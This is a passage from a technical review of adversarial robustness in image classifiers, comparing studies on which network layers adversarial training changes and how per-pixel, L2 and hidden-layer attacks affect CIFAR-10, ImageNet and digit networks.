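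*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* repeated the experiment with a network of the same design. Per-pixel training gave 90.3% accuracy under per-pixel attacks with a limit of 0.3, but only 13.6% under L2 attacks and 4.2% under L1 attacks. The researchers then trained a network on a single attack that computes a candidate move for each of the three norms at every step and keeps the one that raises the loss most. This network had fewer thresholding filters and scored 62.7% under per-pixel attacks, 67.9% under L2 attacks and 65.0% under L1 attacks. It withstood all of these attacks on 58.4% of the images, compared with 3.7% for the network trained only on per-pixel changes. Across the researchers' networks, those with more thresholding filters tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that don't use gradients. This is only a correlation, but it fits the mechanism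 that Tramèr and Boneh describe.

Schott and colleagues say that the 2017 network "overfits" the per-pixel limit. Tramèr and Boneh consider this somewhat unfair, because the network does exactly what its designers trained it to do. Both are right, because the thresholds solve the training problem well but depend on the limit of 0.3 and on digits being almost entirely black and white.

### Whether colour images show the same

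Photographs are much less suited to thresholds than digits are. Their colour values are spread over the whole range, so they lack the wide gap between ink and background where a threshold could go. A threshold would also erase any of the picture's own detail that falls below it. But the usual limit for photographs, 8/255, is about a tenth of the limit for digits, so a filter would have much less to erase.

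In *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (2022), Gavrikov and Keuper looked for such filters in 71 robust networks that RobustBench lists for the per-pixel limit. These networks have 13 designs and contain about 616 million 3 × 3 filters. The researchers described every filter in these networks, and in ordinary networks of the same designs, as a mixture of nine basic patterns. They then measured how much the mixtures differed between the robust and ordinary networks at each depth.

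On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the differences were large in the first layer, small in the layers after it, and large again in the last fifth of the network. The first-layer difference disappeared when Gavrikov and Keuper pooled the first layer's filters with the second's. On ImageNet, the differences were much smaller and peaked about three-quarters of the way through. But the study left out the first layers of the ImageNet networks because those layers use larger filters. Gavrikov and Keuper expect the same pattern in those layers but did not check.

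The evidence for thresholds is weaker than these measurements. Gavrikov and Keuper looked at pictures of the first-layer filters and saw that almost all the robust networks had many filters that only compute a weighted sum of a pixel's red, green and blue values. They hypothesise that such a filter, followed by a ReLU unit, acts as a threshold. To illustrate this, they showed the output of some of these filters in one CIFAR-10 network for a picture of a cat, before and after an attack. The attack's effect vanished in parts of the picture, such as the cat or the background, depending on the filter.

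A first-layer filter can plausibly erase small pixel changes, but only where it also erases the picture. Suppose a filter adds up the three colour values, subtracts 1.5 and outputs zero if the result is negative. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can change the sum by at most 0.094. If a patch of the picture has a sum of 1.3, the filter outputs zero with or without the attack. If the sum is 2, the filter outputs 0.5, and the attacker can change that to anything from about 0.41 to 0.59. The network needs other filters to detect what is in the erased patches, and those filters let the attack through. One picture can't show how much of a network's robustness comes from this effect.

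Attacks on CIFAR-10 networks also suggest that thresholds, if these networks have any, matter much less than they do in digit networks. Tramèr and Boneh attacked their per-pixel networks with L1 attacks on both datasets. On digits, their gradient-based attack left accuracy at 66.9%, while the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 15.0%. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attack was stronger, leaving accuracy at 19.4%, compared with 52.7% under the Pointwise Attack. If the CIFAR-10 network's first layer hid most of the image from gradients, as the digit network's does, the gradient-based attack should have failed there too.

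The large differences in the deepest layers are harder to interpret. Ordinary networks had mostly similar deep filters that resembled a simple blur, while robust networks had more varied ones. This may mean that robustness doesn't come from the first layer alone. But Gavrikov and Keuper suggest another explanation, that ordinary training leaves much of a large network unused, while adversarial training, a harder task, uses more of it. Many of the robust networks had also trained on extra images that the ordinary ones did not have. Comparing weights shows where training changed a network, but finding out which changes made it robust requires experiments that retrain parts of it.

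In *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2022) agree that the early layers matter, but for nearly the opposite reason. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with per-pixel limits from 1/255 to 12/255 and recorded the size of the largest weight in each filter. These weights were much larger in the first two layers than elsewhere, so the researchers concluded that those layers are mainly responsible for passing the attack to the rest of the network.

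That conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement. A filter computes a weighted sum, so under a per-pixel limit its sensitivity depends on the sum of its weights' absolute values, not on the largest one. A filter with a single weight of 1 amplifies an attack less than one with nine weights of 0.5. A thresholding filter would also have a large isolated weight, so the finding is also consistent with a first layer that blocks small changes.

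A second piece of evidence comes from Sridhar and colleagues, who rounded the output of one part of the network, which should remove small changes. They reported that this helped most after the first or second layer. For a network trained and attacked at 8/255, rounding after the first layer raised accuracy from 48.8% to 51.0% on images made for the unrounded network. The gain disappeared when the attack took the rounding into account, with accuracy at 48.7%. Against that attack, rounding after the last block of layers did slightly better, at 49.6%, so these results give no reason to single out the first two layers.

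Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. The adversarial training used an L2 limit instead of a per-pixel one. In all three networks, the robust version's first-layer filters looked smoother and less colourful. With adversarial training, a measure of roughness averaged over all convolutional layers fell from 110 to 64 in AlexNet and from 37 to 23 in GoogLeNet, but rose slightly in ResNet-50, from 18 to 20.

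A smooth filter averages neighbouring pixels rather than applying a threshold. When Chen and colleagues added random noise to photographs, the robust AlexNet's first-layer output became hardly any rougher, while the ordinary AlexNet passed the noise on. They concluded that most of the noise removal happens in the early layers. But averaging only cancels random noise, and an attacker can move neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Smoothing the first layer is therefore not enough to stop a per-pixel attack, as Raju and Lipasti's experiment with stop signs showed.

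## Which layers adversarial training changes: networks retrained block by block

Several groups have looked for the layers that make a network robust by retraining one part of it, keeping the rest fixed, and attacking the result. Such experiments help to test an argument that robustness to small pixel changes may not extend much further:

1. The attacker can change each colour value only slightly, and independently of the others. Filters that cover a small patch of the image can therefore remove much of the change.
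2. If the early layers let the change through, it grows. The later layers then receive features that no clean image produces, and they cannot recover the correct label.
3. Adversarial training with a per-pixel limit therefore mainly changes the early layers.
4. A sticker or a rotated object enters the network as real edges and colours, which the early layers are right to pass on. Per-pixel training may therefore do little against such changes.

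### How a small change grows

Two earlier papers on removing adversarial noise describe this growth. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) studies a program that cleans an image before a classifier receives it. Even when the program removes most of the noise, the remainder grows from layer to layer in the classifier and can still make the output wrong. The paper therefore trains the program to restore the classifier's late-layer features instead of the pixels. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) compares a ResNet-50's activations for clean and attacked photographs. The attack produced activations that were absent for the clean photograph, and these could overwhelm the activations caused by the real object.

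Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, measured the growth with a perturbation-to-signal ratio:

ratio at layer l = ‖fₗ(x + d) − fₗ(x)‖ ÷ ‖fₗ(x)‖

Here fₗ(x) is the list of activations after layer l, and the bars denote Euclidean length. A ratio of 0.03 means the attack has changed the layer's output by 3% of its length. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio grew from layer to layer, while adversarial training kept it much lower. The gap between the two networks widened fastest in the early layers and more slowly after that. Bakiskan and colleagues conclude that a network has to weaken the change early, before it grows too large.

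A simple calculation shows that growth alone can't be the reason. Suppose the ratio starts at 0.03 and grows by a factor of 1.3 in each of 16 layers. It ends at 0.03 × 1.3¹⁶, or about 2.0, so the change is twice as large as the signal. Now suppose that training reduces the factor to 0.9 in four of the layers:

| Layers with a factor of 0.9 | Ratio after 4 layers | After 12 layers | After 16 layers |
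|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
| The first four | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| The last four | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The final ratio is 0.46 wherever the four layers are, because the order of multiplication does not matter. If early layers matter more, it must be because they can hold the growth down more easily. This is plausible because the change is still a faint, meaningless pattern near the input. By the time it nears the output, it has become activations that resemble parts of an object, and a layer that suppressed them would also suppress the activations produced by parts of real objects.

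The ratio can't test this explanation because it measures only the size of a change, not its direction. A change with a ratio of 0.46 can alter the label if it points towards "ship", and one with a ratio of 2.0 is harmless if the later layers ignore its direction. Bakiskan and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is only approximate.

### Retraining the layers before or after a cutoff

In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided two residual networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two VGG-type networks (plain chains of convolutional layers) into six modules each. They first trained each whole network, either ordinarily or adversarially. Then they chose a cutoff, reset all the modules on one side of it to random weights, and retrained those modules with the other method while keeping the rest frozen. Each cutoff gives four experiments, because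 either side can be retrained and the original training can be of either kind.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used seven-step PGD at 8/255 for training and 200-step PGD from a single start for testing. Adversarially retraining the early modules of an ordinary network made it robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. In the reverse experiment, retraining only the first two modules of a robust network with ordinary training removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy.

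They then moved the cutoff one layer at a time through a ResNet-18. Adversarially retraining the first layer gave the largest single gain, but no layer was responsible for most of the robustness, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. They also tried every combination of modules, and the median robust accuracy was always lower when the initial modules lacked adversarial training.

The pattern was less clear on larger images. On Imagenette, a set of full-sized photographs from ten ImageNet categories, the later modules mattered more than on CIFAR-10. On full ImageNet, Siddiqui and Breuel tested only a ResNet-50, trained with a one-step attack at 4/255. The initial modules alone were not enough, and the third, fourth and fifth modules also played a large part. Siddiqui and Breuel call these three modules middle-level, but the fifth is the last one before the final classifier.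 They suggest two possible reasons why the later modules matter more here. Objects in larger images cover more pixels, so the network has to combine information over wider areas, and most of the weights are in the later modules.

Siddiqui and Breuel nevertheless conclude that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" for robustness. Their ImageNet results contradict the claim that it is sufficient, unless "early" covers almost the whole network.

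In the earlier *Adversarially robust transfer learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) divided the 2017 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network into 17 blocks. They reset the last block and retrained it on clean images, then did the same with the last two, and so on. Retraining only the deepest blocks raised robust accuracy slightly, but it fell suddenly once they retrained more blocks. They credit the network's robustness to its deep features. This is compatible with Siddiqui and Breuel's results, though it sounds like the opposite, because a deep feature depends on every layer before it.

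Shafahi and colleagues also showed that some of this robustness carries over to new categories. They took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 and trained a new final layer on clean CIFAR-10 images. The resulting network classified 17.7% of images correctly under twenty-step PGD, compared with 0.0% when they started from an ordinary network. The earlier layers can therefore provide some robustness even when the final layer has never been trained on attacked images.

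The final layer can still affect robustness. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that retraining only this layer on clean images raised the clean accuracy of robust networks but lowered their robust accuracy by more. Robustness depends partly on which features the final layer uses.

### Early and late layers in four combinations

Bakiskan and colleagues gave each experiment a four-character code, in which the first two characters describe the early layers and the last two describe the late ones. "A" stands for adversarial training and "N" for ordinary training, while "1" marks the layers kept from the first round of training and "2" the layers they reset and retrained. In A1N2, for example, they trained the whole network adversarially, froze the early layers, and retrained the late ones on clean images. A2N1 also ends with adversarially trained early layers and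 ordinary late ones, but they trained the whole network on clean images first and then retrained the early layers adversarially.

They also retrained each part in the same way as before, in combinations such as A1A2, because resetting layers can by itself affect a network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 100-step PGD at 8/255 for a residual network with 17 convolutional layers on its main path. The fully adversarially trained network scored 48.4%.

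| Convolutional layers in the early part | A1N2 | A2N1 | N1A2 | N2A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 13.6% | 43.1% | 0.2% |
| 9 | 12.5% | 29.8% | 17.5% | 0.0% |
| 11 | 19.1% | 43.2% | Training failed | 0.0% |
| 13 | 29.3% | 45.8% | Training failed | 0.1% |
| 17 | 45.1% | 49.1% | Training failed | 0.0% |

A layer's contribution to robustness depends on the order of training as well as the layer's position. With eleven layers in the early part, A1N2 and A2N1 both have adversarially trained early layers and ordinary late ones, but A1N2 scores 19% and A2N1 scores 43%. In A2N1, the early layers were trained last, against an attack on the whole network, so they could adapt to the weaknesses of the late layers. In A1N2, the late layers were trained last and only on clean images, so their training did not discourage reliance on fragile patterns that still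 got through. For every division in the table, the network is more robust when the adversarial training comes second.

Splitting the network near the middle gives the fairest comparison between early and late layers. Adversarially retraining the first nine layers of an ordinary network gave 29.8% accuracy under attack, and retraining the remaining layers gave 17.5%. In the opposite experiments on a robust network, ordinary retraining of the first nine layers left 0.0%, and ordinary retraining of the rest left 12.5%. The first half matters more both times, although it holds only about 6% of the weights in a standard ResNet-18, a network of this size. However, the network with adversarially retrained early layers had a clean accuracy of only 52.0%, compared with 72.5% for the one with retrained late layers.

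When Bakiskan and colleagues froze the first five layers after ordinary training and adversarially trained the rest, the network scored 43.1%, only about five points below full adversarial training. Changing the earliest layers is therefore not strictly necessary in this network, contrary to Siddiqui and Breuel's conclusion. The results may disagree partly because Siddiqui and Breuel used residual networks whose first layers, designed for larger images, shrink the picture much sooner. The VGG network depended more on its early layers. It scored 33.5% with two of its 13 convolutional layers frozen after ordinary training, compared with 42.5% for full adversarial training, and it could not learn at all with four frozen.

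Retraining a single layer gives stronger evidence that the early layers matter. When Bakiskan and colleagues retrained one layer of the robust residual network on clean images and froze all the others, robust accuracy fell to 14.1% for the first layer, 32.6% for the fourteenth and 39.2% for the seventeenth. One likely reason is that an ordinary early layer receives the whole image and can pass on fragile patterns that the robust version had suppressed, while a late layer receives only what earlier layers have passed on. The experiment therefore measures how much damage an ordinary layer can do in each position, which may differ from how much adversarial training changed that layer. In the reverse experiment, adversarially retraining a single layer of an ordinary network never gave more than 9.7% robust accuracy, and the network with that score had only 16.9% clean accuracy.

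### Lower loss without higher accuracy

The results for A1N2 fit poorly with the title of Bakiskan and colleagues' paper. This network had four adversarially trained layers, about a quarter of the total, followed by ordinarily trained late layers, and its robust accuracy was 0.2%. They argue that accuracy is the wrong measure here and that the loss is more informative. A1N2's average loss under attack was 27.1, compared with 49.8 for a network whose two parts both had ordinary training. As they added more adversarially trained layers, the loss fell nearly exponentially, with the steepest drop at the start.

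In their two-label example, a network that gives the wrong label a probability of 99% is much further from the right answer than one that gives it 51%, but both count as wrong. Improving from 99% to 51% therefore doesn't change accuracy.

A loss of 27.1 is still nowhere near success. It corresponds to a probability of about two in a trillion for the correct label, which must have the highest probability for the network to be right. The loss also depends on how large the network's raw scores are. When a network is this confidently wrong, the loss is almost equal to the gap between the top score and the correct label's score, so halving every score would roughly halve the loss without correcting any predictions. The drop from 49.8 to 27.1 could therefore reflect real progress towards robustness, smaller scores, or both. Measuring accuracy under smaller limits, such as 1/255 or 2/255, would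 show more clearly whether the early layers had made the network harder to fool.

The same results are evidence against the idea that filters can remove the attack locally. In a network with the usual 3 × 3 filters, a unit in the fifth layer responds to a patch of 11 × 11 pixels. By the ninth layer, after the first reduction in image size, the patch is 25 × 25, and a CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide. Training the early layers gave little robust accuracy until it included layers whose units respond to most of the picture. The digit network described in the previous section removes small changes one pixel at a time, but these experiments give no sign that a CIFAR-10 network can do so.

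Bakiskan and colleagues ran each experiment only once, because there were so many, so they could not report error bars. This matters little for differences as large as 1% against 43%, and neighbouring cutoffs gave similar results. But they tested only two fairly small networks, and only on CIFAR-10.

### Whether later layers can recover

When Bakiskan and colleagues froze eleven or more ordinarily trained layers and trained the rest adversarially, the network ended up guessing at random. The same late layers reached 46.4% accuracy when the frozen early layers came from a robust network, so the failure was not caused by having too few trainable layers. They think the attack's change to the features had already grown too large for the late layers to learn from them.

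Siddiqui and Breuel recorded activations at random positions in 1,000 images, both clean and attacked, and plotted them in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar activations close together. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the clean and attacked activations already formed noticeably different patterns after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. An attacked picture of a frog produced activations unlike those of any clean image, rather than the activations of a ship. In the adversarially trained network, the two sets overlapped closely. Siddiqui and Breuel infer that successful attacks on robust networks imitate real features, so methods that look for unusual activations may not detect these attacks.

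Other experiments found that attacked images keep much of their original content deep inside the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, trained a simple classifier (a linear probe) on the activations of each layer of a ResNet-152 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They attacked the network's final output with a limit of 8/255. The probes in nearly all the layers still gave the original label almost as often as before, and the probability of the attacker's label rose only in the last few layers. *FDA* (2019) similarly found that a picture reconstructed from the deep features of a PGD image looked very much like one reconstructed from the clean original.

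Siddiqui and Breuel showed that attacked features differ from clean ones, but features that look unusual in a t-SNE plot can still contain enough information to identify the object.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also aimed attacks at the probes. An attack that reduced an early probe's accuracy to zero had little effect on the middle and late ones, so disturbing early features does not necessarily mislead the rest of the network. When the attack targets the final output instead, PGD selects changes whose effects persist through every layer, so the later layers are unlikely to correct them.

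If the middle layers still encode the right answer, a defender could try to classify images from them. *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports that classifying from the middle and late layers of an ordinary ResNet-18 gave 46.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 4.9% at the network's normal output. But the middle layers of an ordinary network seem to resist attacks mainly when the attacker ignores them, so this accuracy may drop if an attack targets the layers the defender uses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan built a defence from the predictions of many layers and several resolutions of each image. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that this defence masked its gradients and that adaptive attacks lowered its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

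*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that cancelling an attack's effects in a vision transformer's first layer alone restored high accuracy, while cancelling them only in the last layers left accuracy near zero. This fits the early-layer argument but calls for similar caution, because almost any network would recover if the effects were cancelled in its first layer, leaving nothing for later layers to amplify.

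In a residual network, adversarially trained late layers can largely make up for five early layers with ordinary training, but not for eleven. The claim that later layers cannot recover is therefore too strong, although it holds for later layers with ordinary training when the attack is designed to change the output.

### Why early features can look unchanged

*Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities* (Cianfarani, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) reports a result that seems to contradict the importance of early layers. In ordinary networks, attacked and clean images produced very similar features in the early layers, up to the first third of the network on Imagenette and Imagewoof (another small subset of ImageNet), but the similarity fell almost to zero by the last layer. If the attack hardly affects the early layers, it is unclear what adversarial training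 could improve there.

They used a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose X and Y are tables of activations with one row for each image. X might come from clean images and Y from attacked versions of the same images. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A CKA of 1 means that the two tables arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and a CKA of 0 means that the arrangements have nothing in common.

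Applying both measures to the same example mostly resolves the conflict. For a layer with a single unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the unit's clean and attacked activations. If the attack's effect on the unit is uncorrelated with the clean activation and r times as large, CKA is 1 ÷ (1 + r²). In the earlier calculation, r nearly quadrupled over the first five layers, from 0.03 to 0.11, but CKA fell only to 0.99. After all 16 layers, r was 2.0, which gives a CKA of 0.2. Early features can therefore look almost unchanged even though the attack's effect has begun the growth that later changes the label.

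This also helps explain why t-SNE showed a difference after the first block. Because t-SNE compares each activation with its closest neighbours, it can separate two groups that differ by a small but consistent shift, whereas CKA mostly reflects the largest differences between images.

In adversarially trained networks, clean and attacked features remained similar until about the last ten layers. This may be because the early and middle layers limit how much the difference between them grows, but Cianfarani and colleagues point out that their method can only find correlations.

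Cianfarani and colleagues also tracked the features during training. In both ordinary and adversarial training, the output of the first two blocks of a wide residual network was close to its final form after ten passes through the data. The late layers took longer and changed abruptly between passes. Robust overfitting began after about 30 passes, and from then on the late layers changed considerably but the early ones did not. The researchers therefore conclude that this overfitting happens mainly in the late layers.

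Both findings can be true, because early layers may be mainly responsible for weakening the attack while late layers determine how well that robustness carries over to new images. Better early filters would not stop the late layers from memorising the training set. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT* (2024) tries to reduce overfitting by adversarially fine-tuning only the layers that score highest on a "criticality index", wherever they are in the network.

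Early layers settle quickly in both ordinary and robust networks, and Cianfarani and colleagues also suggest that they therefore play similar roles in both. This doesn't follow, since two layers can settle equally fast on different solutions. When the researchers compared an ordinary network directly with a robust one, the features were very different. Gavrikov and Keuper likewise found large differences between the first-layer filters of ordinary and robust CIFAR networks.

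Adversarial training also made distant layers more alike, and the effect grew with the training limit. Making the network wider did little to reverse it. The early-layer argument depends on early layers detecting edges and late ones detecting objects. This difference seems to be weaker in robust networks, so it is harder to attribute a particular change to early layers alone.

### Measuring the robustness of part of a network

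Craig, Andle and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Subnetwork Contributions to Adversarial Robustness*, tried to prove that robust early layers can make the rest of a network robust. They call the early part, F, semirobust if some function G can still read the label from its output under attack. With labels of +1 and −1, the condition is

average over images of [ the minimum of y × G(F(x + d)) over all permitted d ] ≥ γ

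where y is the correct label and γ is the required level of agreement. Their main theorem states that the later layers are also semirobust if two assumptions hold. The first is that each layer's output shares enough information with the output of the layer before it. The second is that, under attack, a reading from each later layer agrees with the correct label better than a reading from the preceding layer, by at least a fixed amount.

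The second assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion, because if every layer improves on the one before it even under attack, the later layers are bound to do well. The theorem doesn't explain why an ordinary late layer would improve in this way, and Craig and colleagues' experiments suggest that late layers often don't.

They put the late layers of an ordinary network back on top of adversarially trained early ones and tested the result with AutoAttack. They then froze the early layers and gave the late ones a short period of adversarial training:

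| Network and dataset | Late layers replaced | Fully robust network | With ordinary late layers | After retraining them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 39.5% | 32.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 39.5% | 16.6% | 40.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 41.7% | 28.3% | 43.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 21.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 12 | 20.3% | 0.1% | 21.5% |

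Robust early layers did not guarantee a robust network. With four ordinary late layers on CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 kept most of its robust accuracy (14.7%, compared with 17.4%), but the wide network lost more than three-quarters of its robust accuracy. With twelve, both had almost none left. Some of the loss may come from joining layers that had not trained together. But the late layers needed very little adversarial training to catch up, averaging from one to about eight passes through the data. This is some of the better evidence that early layers matter, because it suggests that the rest is comparatively easy to learn once they are robust. Craig and colleagues found that the amount of shared information was often about as high in the ordinary late layers as in the retrained ones, so it explains little of the difference in robustness.

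The definition of semirobustness has another problem, which *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) identifies in a related measure by Bhagoji and colleagues. That measure is how far an attacker must change two images before a network's early layers give the same output for both. Once the outputs are identical, no later layer can tell the images apart, so this distance limits the robust accuracy of any classifier built on those early layers.

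Early layers rarely give exactly the same output for two different images. A function that never does so is called injective, and every injective function counts as perfectly robust under this measure. Suppose injective early layers shrink the difference between a frog and a ship to a millionth of its size and enlarge the attacker's pattern a thousandfold. They would still count as perfectly robust, because a later layer could in principle reverse both changes and recover the original image.

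The measure attributes all of the network's weakness to layers that reduce the number of values, because only those layers have to merge different images. Convolutional networks usually have such layers only near the end. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but a layer with 160 filters at full resolution, as in the wide 2017 network, outputs 160 × 32 × 32 = 163,840. By this measure, most of the layers in such a network would look perfectly robust with or without adversarial training.

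The same objection applies to semirobustness, because G can be any function. If F is injective, G can first undo F and then apply the best robust classifier. Ordinary early layers would then count as semirobust, so the definition could not distinguish them from adversarially trained ones.

Wang and Cullina address this by multiplying the layer's output by a random matrix that reduces it to fewer values, then applying the measure to the result. A random projection preserves large differences better than small ones, so features score well only if the differences between classes are large compared with the effect of the attack. This seems closer to what matters in practice, because later layers have to learn from the features they receive. Bakiskan and colleagues' failed training runs suggest that later layers can't always undo what earlier layers do, even when it is mathematically possible.

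### Changes that early layers should pass on

The least tested part of the argument is the claim that per-pixel training won't protect against changes that early layers rightly pass on. Siddiqui and Breuel, Bakiskan and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues, and Craig and colleagues all trained and attacked their networks under per-pixel limits. Their experiments give evidence about where robustness to small pixel changes comes from, but not about whether the same layers protect against stickers or rotations.

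The claim also doesn't follow from the importance of early layers alone. Adversarial training changes the late layers too, and those changes might help against an altered object even if they add little under a per-pixel attack. On ImageNet, later modules contributed more, so there is less reason to expect the protection to be limited to the early ones.

Cianfarani and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by comparing networks trained against five kinds of attack: per-pixel, L2 and JPEG changes, snow, and Gabor stripes. The features of the per-pixel and L2 networks were about as similar as those of two networks trained against the same kind of attack. The JPEG network was closer to these two than the snow and Gabor networks were, and the snow network most resembled the Gabor network. Training against visible patterns therefore seems to change a network differently from training against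 small pixel changes. But similarity between features is a poor predictor of protection. As described earlier, per-pixel training gave a ResNet-50 some robustness to snow and almost none to Gabor stripes.

There is also evidence that early layers help with larger changes. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) studied natural corruptions, changes that no attacker has chosen. It found that the early layers of ordinary networks become robust to these corruptions early in training, then lose that robustness as training continues. Stabilising those layers improved the finished networks. So even if per-pixel robustness comes mainly from early layers, it might still extend to some larger changes.

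A more direct test would use stickers, rotations and snow to attack two of Bakiskan and colleagues' networks and an ordinary network for comparison. The first of the two was adversarially trained in full and scored 48.4% under the per-pixel attack. The second had five ordinary early layers and adversarially trained later ones, and scored 43.1%. If the second network did as well as the first in the new test, the protection against these changes would have to come from the later layers. If neither did better than the ordinary network, the argument would have its first direct support.

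## Attacking and training the hidden layers directly

PGD can also attack a hidden layer, changing its activations instead of the pixels. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, tried this on networks trained against ordinary PGD. The layers after the attacked one were easier to fool on their own than the network as a whole. This fits the early-layer argument that per-pixel training leaves the later layers fragile, but an attacker who can change only the pixels cannot always exploit that fragility.

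### Fragile later layers

Kumari and colleagues split each network after a chosen layer. Call the early part f and the later part g, so that the network computes g(f(x)). To attack g, they needed a limit on how far the activations f(x) could move, and they derived it from ordinary attacks. They made PGD images within the per-pixel limit, recorded the largest change in any activation at the chosen layer, and set the hidden limit in proportion to the average:

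hidden limit ∝ average over test images of ‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖∞

PGD could then change each activation at that layer by up to this limit. The attack generally succeeded more often at deeper layers, although robustness rose again in the last few.

They also estimated how strongly each later part amplified random noise. Adversarial training had reduced the amplification of the whole network but had no consistent effect on the later parts alone. Random noise is a weak test, so this is only rough evidence that most of the stabilising happens in the early layers.

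Their remedy was to fine-tune the network on both kinds of attack. For each batch, they ran PGD on the pixels and, separately, on the activations that the clean images produced at one hidden layer. They then updated the weights to lower a mixture of the two losses, giving the hidden-layer loss a weight of 0.8. On CIFAR-10, this took only two passes through the data. The table gives accuracy under 100-step pixel PGD, using the best hidden layer for each dataset, and compares the method with two other kinds of fine-tuning:

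| Dataset | More pixel PGD training | Random noise at a hidden layer | PGD at a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.2% | 46.4% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.5% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad categories) | 16.0% | 17.3% | 20.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% |

Clean accuracy rose by about half a point on the two CIFAR datasets and fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet.

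Most of the CIFAR-10 gain remained under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Croce and Hein measured 49.1% accuracy for this network and 44.0% for the 2017 one. However, the CIFAR-10 network released with the *robustness* library, which had only ordinary PGD training, scored 49.3% in the same test. Hidden-layer training improved the network that Kumari and colleagues started from, but other choices in ordinary training can matter just as much.

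### Hidden changes that no image can cause

A network can be completely robust to changes in its input and still have a fragile hidden layer. Suppose the input is a single value, x, and the hidden layer has two units that both copy it, so h₁ = x and h₂ = x. The score is

1 + 10 × (h₁ − h₂)

and the network answers "frog" when the score is positive. Changing x moves both units by the same amount, so the score is always 1 and no attack on the input can succeed. With an input limit of 0.1, each unit can move by 0.1, and a hidden limit based on this would also be 0.1. But an attacker at the hidden layer can lower h₁ by 0.1 and raise h₂ by 0.1. The score falls to −1, and the label changes.

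A hidden-layer attacker has far more of this freedom in real networks. Many of their layers output far more values than the image contains, so images can produce only a very small fraction of the possible combinations of activations. The limit on hidden activations is also loose, because it lets every activation move as far as the most affected one typically does under a real attack.

A successful hidden-layer attack therefore shows that the later layers would fail if the early ones produced certain patterns, but not that any permitted image would produce those patterns. Kumari and colleagues acknowledge that a network can be stable as a whole even when its parts are not, although stability in both parts guarantees it for the whole.

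They also tried to turn hidden-layer attacks into images. Their program found a change to the activations that fooled the later layers, searched within the per-pixel limit for an image that reproduced it, and repeated the two steps. On CIFAR-10 this reduced accuracy to 47.5%, about the same as ten-step PGD (47.4%). On handwritten digits it reduced accuracy to 90.8%, slightly lower than PGD did (92.5%). Either the permitted images couldn't produce most of the damaging hidden changes, or the search was poor at finding the images that could. The hidden layers' fragility may matter more for stickers or rotations, which these experiments didn't test.

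### Using hidden features to attack the pixels

Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, found a more effective way to use hidden layers in a pixel attack. They froze the network and trained a small extra classifier on the output of each residual block. They ran PGD on the image with a loss that mixed the network's own scores with those of one extra classifier. They tried several mixtures and ignored the extra classifier once it was wrong. They clipped every step to the per-pixel limit, so the attack produces an image that an attacker could submit, unlike a change made directly to the activations. The second-to-last residual block was usually the most useful layer.

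The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255:

| Defence | 100-step PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.5% | 53.1% | 52.9% |
| Neural level sets | 79.8% | 40.2% | 39.8% |
| Feature scattering | 69.0% | 36.6% | 35.9% |
| Stylized adversarial defense | 78.7% | 13.4% | 11.1% |
| Manifold regularization | 77.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |

LAFEAT did far better than PGD on the last four defences but only slightly better than AutoAttack, which uses no hidden features. Much of its advantage over PGD must therefore come from improvements like those in AutoAttack, such as rescaled scores and shrinking step sizes.

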